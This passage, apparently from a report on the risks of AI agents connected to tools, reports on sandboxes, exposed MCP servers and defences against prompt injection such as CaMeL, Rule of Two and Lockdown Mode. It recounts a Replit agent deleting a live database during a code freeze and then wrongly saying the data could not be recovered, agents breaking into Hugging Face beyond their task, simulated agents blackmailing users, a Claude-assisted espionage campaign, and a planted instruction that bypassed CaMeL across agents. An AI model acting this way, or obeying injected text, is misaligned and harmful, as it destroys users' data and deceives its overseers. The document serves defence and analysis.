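 "arguments": {"query": "DELETE FROM tasks WHERE status = 'done'"}}
```

The first call counts the finished tasks and the second deletes them. Both name the same tool and fit the same schema, so the host can't tell them apart without interpreting the command inside. If the model left out the `WHERE` clause in the second call, the call would delete every task, finished or not.

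One or two general tools can replace thousands of narrow ones. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, has an API with more than 2,500 operations, according to Tomé and Curry's *Code Mode*. Giving a model a separate tool for each would take 1.17 million tokens of definitions. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* instead uses two tools, one for searching the API and one for running code that uses it, which together take about 1,000 tokens. But with this approach, a developer can no longer limit the model simply by leaving a dangerous tool off the list.

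Cloudflare's code tool still gives access to only one company's services. A tool that runs Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer, gives broader access. Willison (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that an agent with Bash can do almost anything a person could do by typing commands. It can write a program, install it, run it and read the error messages, which is why coding agents are so useful.

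Code also repeats mistakes quickly. An agent that changes customer records one call at a time might get three wrong before somebody notices, but a program that loops over 50,000 records could get them all wrong in a few seconds. The model would see only the line the program printed at the end.

General tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, and 94% of those general-tool downloads involved tools that could act to change things. Most tools that could only read were narrow.

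### What the sandbox allows

A narrow tool allows only the actions in its definition, but what a model can do with a code tool depends on the files and passwords stored on the computer that runs the code, and on which other computers that computer can contact.

In 2023, OpenAI tightly limited ChatGPT's code interpreter. It ran code in a sandbox behind a firewall, with only temporary disk space. Files and variables lasted through a conversation, so one program could build on another, but the session had a maximum length. Resource limits stopped a runaway program from using up OpenAI's computing capacity. The code had no internet access, so it could not send a user's spreadsheet to a stranger or attack another company's website. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking internet access made the interpreter less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

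The word "initial" turned out to be accurate, as OpenAI's later products show:

| Product | What the model could run | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT code interpreter, March 2023 | Python | None |
| Codex, May 2025 | Coding tasks in a container holding the user's code | None |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | Bash, Python and ten other languages | Software packages through an OpenAI server, and some file downloads |
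| Codex, later version | Coding tasks, as before | Off by default, but users can allow chosen sites or all sites |

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, launched without internet access. This was a handicap, because most software depends on packages that other people have published online. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users can now give the agent access to a ready-made list of sites for getting such packages, or remove the restriction altogether. They can also limit the agent to requests that fetch information. The list includes GitHub, where anyone can post, so even a cautious user who chooses it may expose the agent to prompt injection.

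ChatGPT's sandbox gained more selective access to the internet, and still could not make general requests. When Willison asked for twenty years of air quality figures for Los Angeles, ChatGPT found a spreadsheet online, downloaded it into the sandbox and analysed it there. Willison then tested whether the download tool could be used to steal data by asking it to open an address with extra data attached. The tool rejected the address because it had not already appeared in the conversation. A short piece of data did get out through another of ChatGPT's tools, but a filter stopped a longer one. Willison thought the design was probably safe but had not tested it against a determined attacker.

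Python programs in the old sandbox could already run shell commands, so adding Bash mattered less than the change in what could enter the sandbox from outside.

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the user puts inside it, and it offers little protection if the code has a working password for something valuable outside. Many agents don't run in a sandbox. *Exposed by Design* notes that an MCP server on a person's own computer runs with that person's permissions and can access the same files.

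### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin described what the app should do, and the agent wrote and ran the code, a practice called vibe coding. SaaStr reports that after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

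The agent ran some database queries that came back empty, then ran commands that destroyed the data. Nobody had attacked it or asked it to delete anything. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

Those eleven warnings were text in the model's context. They may have made the deletion less likely, but they couldn't block it, and the database accepted the command because the agent had the access to give it. SaaStr considers this the main fault. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. If the two had been separate, the same command would have done little harm, because programmers can usually just make a new test database.

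The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own instructions for users covered returning an app, including its database, to an earlier state. However, the agent had no access to those instructions.

Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as saying it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and reports that it admitted to panicking. Neither statement is good evidence of what happened. The work on the app had taken nine days, though some of the data may have been older. A model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is text it generates when someone asks, and it could have written this one without any record of what caused the deletion.

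Most of the public details come from Lemkin's side, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact and called it unacceptable. The company promised to separate test and live databases, improve recovery, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases, so changes made during development don't directly alter live data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

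### An espionage campaign

The Replit agent did something its user didn't want, but in another case from the same year, users used an agent to do harm.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

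People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Without the model's tools, the attackers would have had to carry out each step themselves. Connecting the model to software that ran its commands meant they needed fewer skilled people, and a shortage of skilled people is one of the usual limits on such operations.

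The model also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had discovered. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks, because someone has to check the results. But they are weak protection, since they also annoy honest customers and AI companies are trying to eliminate them.

This account comes entirely from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic had the best view of what Claude did, but it could not see the attackers' other tools or their planning. It also doesn't explain how it arrived at the 80–90% figure, which is best read as "most of the work". The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its mistaken claim that the attack involved thousands of requests per second.

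Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days and informed the organisations affected. It could do this because the attackers were using its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no supplier could have noticed.

### Actions beyond the task

An agent can also cause harm by doing something neither its user nor an attacker asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned work and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

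Checking users for bad intentions doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because the user may have none. Making the model more capable should reduce mistakes such as inventing passwords and misreading database queries, but it makes the result worse if the model pursues a goal by unacceptable means.

Tools matter as much for misbehaviour as they do for mistakes. Stein points out that the underlying model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour can affect anything. In earlier simulations, for example, agents blackmailed their users, which they could do because they had access to email.

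It isn't always clear whether an agent has made a mistake or gone beyond its task. Lemkin's agent ran commands that Lemkin had forbidden. It may have disobeyed, or it may equally have lost track of the instruction or failed to recognise that the commands would break it. The difference affects the remedy, since clearer instructions might help only if the agent had misunderstood.

### Command tools that anyone can use

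Tools can be dangerous even when no model is involved. A stranger can directly use an MCP server that has no login, and if the server has a tool for running commands, the stranger can run them on the server's computer.

*Exposed by Design* looked for such servers in July 2026. Its single researcher searched eleven sources, including package registries and databases of internet scans, on four days that month and confirmed 640 live MCP servers. The researcher ran security tests on 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the people responsible. One server let a search request alter the command it sent to its database. Another could fetch any address a caller supplied, including an internal one that might expose the passwords for its cloud account.

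Across all 640 servers, 687 tools appeared to run system commands without requiring a login. These tools probably came from well under a fifth of the servers, averaging several tools each. The audit gave its most severe rating to servers that offered command tools without a login, and its three searches found 17, 41 and 35 such servers, some of which must have been counted more than once.

Not all of the 687 represent a computer that a stranger could take over. The researcher identified the tools from their names, descriptions and accepted values, and sent only harmless test commands. Some may run in a disposable sandbox, where executing a visitor's code is the purpose of the service, and others on a machine with a company's files, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

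The sample has other limits:

- **Coverage:** A scan in May 2026 found about 21,000 MCP endpoints on the internet, so 640 is roughly 3% of them. The audit also left out servers that run on people's own computers, which may be the majority.
- **Selection:** The researcher could not test 226 of the 640 servers. Some had gone offline, but others refused the test requests, and a server that turns strangers away is likely to be safer than one that doesn't.
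- **Checking:** One person confirmed all 68 vulnerabilities by hand, and nobody has yet measured how often the automatic tests raise false alarms.

Of the 464 servers that the third search found, 193 had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments. Only 9 of the 41 with the most severe rating had disappeared. A command tool that stays online may be part of something that people use, which would make it a greater risk than an abandoned experiment.

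The audit shows that one person, working from public sources, could find dozens of dangerous MCP servers in a month, and that an attacker could do the same. It can't be used to estimate what share of all MCP servers are dangerous.

### Low averages and rare disasters

The figures from Anthropic's API, based on a sample of nearly a million calls, are reassuring about ordinary use. Most of the calls carried little risk, most had some safeguard, and very few did anything permanent. Nearly half were for software development, where programmers can usually test a change and undo it. If connected models were constantly causing damage, a sample this large should have shown it.

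A sample of that size says much less about rare events. Suppose some kind of disaster happens in a fraction *p* of calls, and a random sample of 998,481 contains none. The highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing that result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{998{,}481} = 0.05$$

which gives a *p* of about 3 in a million. Over a billion calls, that would be 3,000 disasters, all consistent with a sample that contained none.

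Anthropic's method makes rare events even harder to see. To protect privacy, it groups similar calls and leaves out groups that come from too few customers. An espionage campaign would look like unusual use by one customer, so this step alone could remove it from the results. The riskiest groups that remained seem to have been mostly security tests.

Averages can also hide large losses. If one call in a million does a million dollars of damage and the rest do none, the average damage is a dollar per call. An AI company might regard that as a tolerable cost spread over all its customers, but the customer who loses the million dollars will not.

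The documented cases over-represent failures, because journalists write about the agent that deleted a database and ignore the ones that edited files correctly. The cases therefore show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. The damage was also limited in two of them. Most of the thirty organisations seem to have kept the attackers out, and Lemkin got the data back. But he did so using a recovery feature that the agent had claimed would not work, which gives little reason for confidence about the next case.

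The past record would also be a poor guide if many agents failed together. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model would affect every agent built on it. If a thousand businesses each have a small, independent chance of losing data, they can expect a small and fairly steady number of losses. But if they all rely on the same model and an update makes it more likely to damage databases, they could lose data in the same week.

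The average risk per tool call matters less to any one business than what its agent can access. A travel site whose agent only looks up fares and drafts replies can tolerate an occasional bad call. If the agent also has the password to the live bookings database, one bad call could delete every booking.

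## What can a platform owner do to limit the harm, and at what cost?

A company such as OpenAI can reject a developer, limit what a connection may do, change how the model handles outside text, or switch off a feature. Each safeguard also blocks some useful work, and some block far more than others.

### Who may build

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what, and can change those rules later. Researchers in AI governance call this structured access. Outsiders send requests through an interface that the company controls, and they can't copy the model or alter it to remove its restrictions. The aim is to keep most people from using the model's dangerous abilities while still letting them use the safe ones. But structured access doesn't stop someone who can do the same job with an open-weight model, and it makes it harder for researchers to study the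 model's inner workings.

At first, in 2020, OpenAI reviewed every application built on GPT-3 before the developer could launch it. It asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. It worried most about products that let people generate a lot of text from any prompt. By early 2021 its rules also excluded whole kinds of product, such as tweet generators.

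OpenAI then dropped most of these requirements, as its announcements and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) show:

| Date | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Get an invitation, then get approval before launching an application |
| November 2021 | Sign up without a waiting list, but still get approval before launch |
| October 2022 | Submit the application for review, but launch without waiting for the result |
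| November 2022 | Nothing in advance, because OpenAI now relied on monitoring |
| November 2026 | Get approval first for a few cases, such as law enforcement uses and services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models |

When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, it credited better safeguards, including a free filter for harmful content. According to a post on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it ended registration a year later because it believed monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and less trouble for developers.

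A reviewer depends on what the developer discloses, and a spammer can describe a spam program as a newsletter tool. Monitoring shows what the program actually sends, but it can only catch misuse that has already begun, and doing so may take months, as it did with AkiraBot.

Widening access gradually, as OpenAI did, helps with common problems but much less with rare ones, which may not appear until everybody has access.

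Review is still compulsory for plugins in ChatGPT's public directory. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* tells developers to verify their identity and provide a video. If the plugin connects to a server, they must also supply five test cases in which it should work and three in which it should refuse or do nothing. If it needs a login, they must provide a test account. Each tool has labels showing whether it only reads and whether it can do something irreversible, and OpenAI can reject a plugin whose labels don't match its behaviour. This should catch broken plugins, mislabelled tools and cruder poisoned descriptions. Developers face delay and uncertainty, since OpenAI gives no estimate of review times and can remove any plugin at any time.

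A one-time review can't catch changes that a developer makes afterwards. OpenAI partly addresses this by scanning each published plugin's server daily and holding back new or altered tool descriptions until they pass automated checks. It also doesn't let a developer simply move a published plugin to a different host, which was the most serious change that Kraishan found in the public MCP registry.

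But according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company keeps a copy of each tool's definition, not of the program behind it, and changes to that program take effect immediately. The travel site's fare search could start storing every traveller's request, or someone could break into the server and add hidden instructions to the results, without changing the tool's name, description or schema. Comparing definitions would not detect either change.

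### What a connection may do

After a plugin is approved, the permissions a user gives it limit the damage it can do. With OAuth, the user logs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions. The service then gives the chatbot's host a token, a code that stands in for her password. The token works only for those permissions, and she can cancel it without changing her password.

A token that only allows reading a calendar can't be used to delete an appointment, no matter what the model writes. Limiting permissions in this way protects against mistakes as well as attacks. If Jason Lemkin's Replit agent had been given read-only access to the live database, the database would have rejected the command that deleted the data.

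Narrow permissions don't prevent harm that stays within them. An assistant allowed to read and send email can send private messages to a stranger without any further permission. Narrow permissions also take work, because somebody has to decide which ones each job needs, and the agent gets stuck when a task needs one it wasn't given. This makes it tempting to grant every permission at the start.

The July 2026 revision of MCP tightened the login rules. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, welcome the removal of weak login methods and of session IDs, which a thief could use to impersonate a user. They also point out a new danger in the identifiers that replaced sessions, such as the shopping basket's `bsk_8f3a`. If these are easy to guess and the server doesn't check who is asking, a stranger could open somebody else's basket. The specification warns developers to check,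 but leaves them to work out how. (Zavodchik and colleagues work for Akamai, which sells protection against attacks like these.)

### Asking the user

A host can also ask the user for approval before it runs a call, but most of the open-source MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues examined don't. More of them (77.2%) let users choose in advance which servers or tools to switch on. The most common combination, found in 40.0% of the applications, was this advance choice and a log, with no approval step. A log helps people work out what went wrong, but only afterwards. Another 20.0% had neither the advance choice nor an approval step, so the model could run any connected tool.

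Asking the user to approve every call doesn't work well either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful. A user who approves 50 calls a day will meet a harmful one about once every 20 days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Expertise may not prevent such mistakes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

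It makes more sense to ask only about the actions that matter. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, so asking about those alone would reduce 1,000 questions to eight. But the host has to identify those eight. It can use the labels on a plugin's tools if they are accurate, but for a general tool like `run_sql` it has to interpret each command. Asking only about irreversible actions would also miss thefts that look like reading, such as a request for a web page with stolen data hidden in the address.

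### Training models and filtering text

Companies also train models to ignore instructions in outside text. When this works, the assistant stays fully useful, but the training only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

A low rate can still be too high. If a model ignores 99% of injected instructions and an attacker makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

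Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in security. An ordinary bug that affects one request in a hundred is a nuisance, but an attacker will look for that one request and repeat it.

A platform owner can also have a separate program screen outside text before the model reads it. Researchers often test such filters on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in areas such as banking and travel, in which some of the data contains injected instructions. The standard attacks are fixed, so a filter can score well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with attacks that adapted to the defence. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive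 ones. Progent restricts the tools an agent can call instead of trying to recognise bad text.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is more useful, because real attackers adapt.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user's request was vague. "Do whatever the email asks" lets whoever wrote the email choose the action, while "Pay this bill of 400 kroner to the electricity company" gives a stranger little chance to change it. Unfortunately, people use assistants largely to avoid spelling everything out.

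### Separating the plan from the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend designing the system so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action even if the model is fooled.

The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. For example, a shop's chatbot could send a customer a link to her latest order. Instructions hidden in the order could not affect the chatbot, but the chatbot also could not tell her when the parcel would arrive.

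CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is much more flexible. Suppose a user asks: "Send my Lisbon itinerary to Anna. Her new address is in her last email." CaMeL would turn this into a short program along these lines:

```python
message = get_last_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_reader("Find Anna's new email address", message)
itinerary = get_file("Lisbon itinerary")
send_email(to=address, attachment=itinerary)
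```

The work then goes as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the program. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and records that the message came from an untrusted source.
3. A second model, the reader, looks for an address in the message. It has no tools, so it can only return text.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the message.
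5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rules for `send_email`. If they allow this recipient to receive the file, it sends the email. Otherwise it can ask the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program has no line for forwarding an inbox. A cleverer attacker might get the model that reads the email to return the attacker's own address. Willison's 2023 proposal to use two separate models was open to this attack, and CaMeL adds the tracking and the final check to stop it.

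The protection doesn't depend on either model noticing an attack, but an attacker can still affect the content of a permitted action. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails a user's schedule to her boss. Text hidden in the calendar could change what the email says, but not who receives it. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules, and strict rules bring back the frequent questions that people stop reading.

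CaMeL also can't carry out some tasks, such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the planning model would have to read the email before making a plan. Ma and colleagues found that attacks were most successful on this kind of request, so part of CaMeL's security comes from being unable to do the riskiest tasks.

The loss of usefulness can be large. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let few attacks through. CaMeL had to be adapted to the test setup, which may have hurt its results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. Results probably depend a lot on the planning model, which has to write a correct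 program without seeing the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. They built a system in which a coordinating agent called a database agent and a messaging agent, and protected all three with CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator put the summary, including an instruction the researchers had planted in the database, into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the planted text as a command, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

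The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to keep the record of where the data came from. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and 0.0% with the remedy. An attacker who knew about the gap left when each agent uses CaMeL alone could target it, even though 0.2% is close to zero. The remedy made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

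Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a much less demanding precaution. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things in one session without supervision: read untrusted text, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If the agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or there must be some other reliable check.

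The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for stealing data, but it also covers actions such as deleting files. A developer can apply it without new software. For example, the travel site's agent could read customers' emails and look up their bookings, as long as a clerk sends the replies. An agent that obeys the rule can still do harm, since one that reads web pages and posts on a forum could spread a stranger's spam. An ordinary email assistant does all three things, so the rule forbids the unattended version that many people would like.

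### Switching off the risky routes

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a setting that removes some of these combinations from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes fixed rules that disable features an attacker could use to get data out. The rules apply whether or not the model recognises an attack. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and began offering it to people with personal accounts in June.

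With the mode on, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of live ones. It can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services, and actions in them, when either conflicts with its protections. Willison (2026) thought the design looked really good. It restricts ChatGPT's ability to send data out, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

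Hidden instructions can still reach the model, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives the example of an uploaded file that causes a wrong answer. In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay available, and an unwise choice can give data a way out again. The mode doesn't change Codex's internet access, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will prevent all data theft. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, published in November 2026, researchers found a gap in Lockdown Mode and OpenAI patched it.

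With Lockdown Mode on, the traveller to Lisbon would have little reason to use a connected chatbot, because a saved page may show last week's fares and agent mode can't book the seat. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people and intended it for executives and security teams. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient, but they then have to remember which chats contain sensitive information.

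OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features such as internet access in Codex. The labels don't remove any features, but they help only people who read them and change what they do.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a model misreads a date and sends a travel plugin a request for the wrong flight, which the plugin books as instructed. The model maker, the plugin's developer and the user, who may have approved the booking, all had a part in the mistake.

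OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) make developers solely responsible for their apps and require them to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims related to those apps. The wording is broad and has no clear exception for the model's own mistakes, so a developer might have to pay for an error in software that it can neither inspect nor fix. OpenAI limits its liability under the terms to $100, as far as the law allows. It may review or remove apps but accepts no duty to monitor them.

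These terms are an agreement between OpenAI and developers, so what the traveller can claim depends instead on the terms she accepted and the law where she lives. OpenAI's usage policies also bar businesses and other users from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as housing, credit and medicine, without human review. A bank that let a model reject loan applications on its own would break this rule.

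Liability prevents the most harm when it falls on whoever can prevent that harm at the lowest cost. A plugin's developer can secure the server and ask for narrow permissions. Only the model maker can train the model to resist injected instructions, and only the host can add an approval step or separate plans from data. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both model maker and host. OpenAI's terms give developers a strong reason to look after their servers, but they weaken its financial reason to fix the parts only it controls, though its reputation, users and regulators still give it other reasons to do so.

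The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies that make models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, treats access to tools as a possible source of serious risk. Signatories commit to testing models with tools and scaffolds that match their expected use. This should prevent a company from testing a model without tools and then releasing it with them. This commitment doesn't solve the problem of tools that outsiders build later, and the code gives plugin developers no duties.

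### Open or tightly controlled?

The best argument for an open platform is that a gatekeeper can't approve uses that nobody has thought of yet. One of the questions in OpenAI's 2020 review was whether the application was a "currently supported use case", and a new use can fail that test just because it is new. The gatekeeper may also compete with the developers it judges, as OpenAI does with Notion.

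Openness also helps security, because outsiders found many of the flaws in ChatGPT's plugins and apps. OpenAI's usage policies now prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". If honest researchers obeyed that rule and attackers ignored it, attackers would find more flaws first.

The argument for tight control is that users can't protect themselves. They can't inspect a plugin's server or see that it has changed, and some of the people at risk, such as friends whose emails the assistant reads, never agreed to anything. A flaw in a popular plugin could also affect many people before anyone noticed. A company that sees requests from all the plugin's users is much better placed to find the problem and switch the plugin off.

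These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. Openness matters most in deciding who may build plugins and for what purpose, because reviewers have to guess at future uses and people's motives. Limiting what a running connection can do requires no such guesses, so control works best there. OpenAI could let anyone publish a fare search and still prevent every plugin, including its own, from combining access to private email, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages unattended. The main drawback would be losing the assistant that handles a person's inbox while she sleeps, which companies are unlikely to give up willingly.
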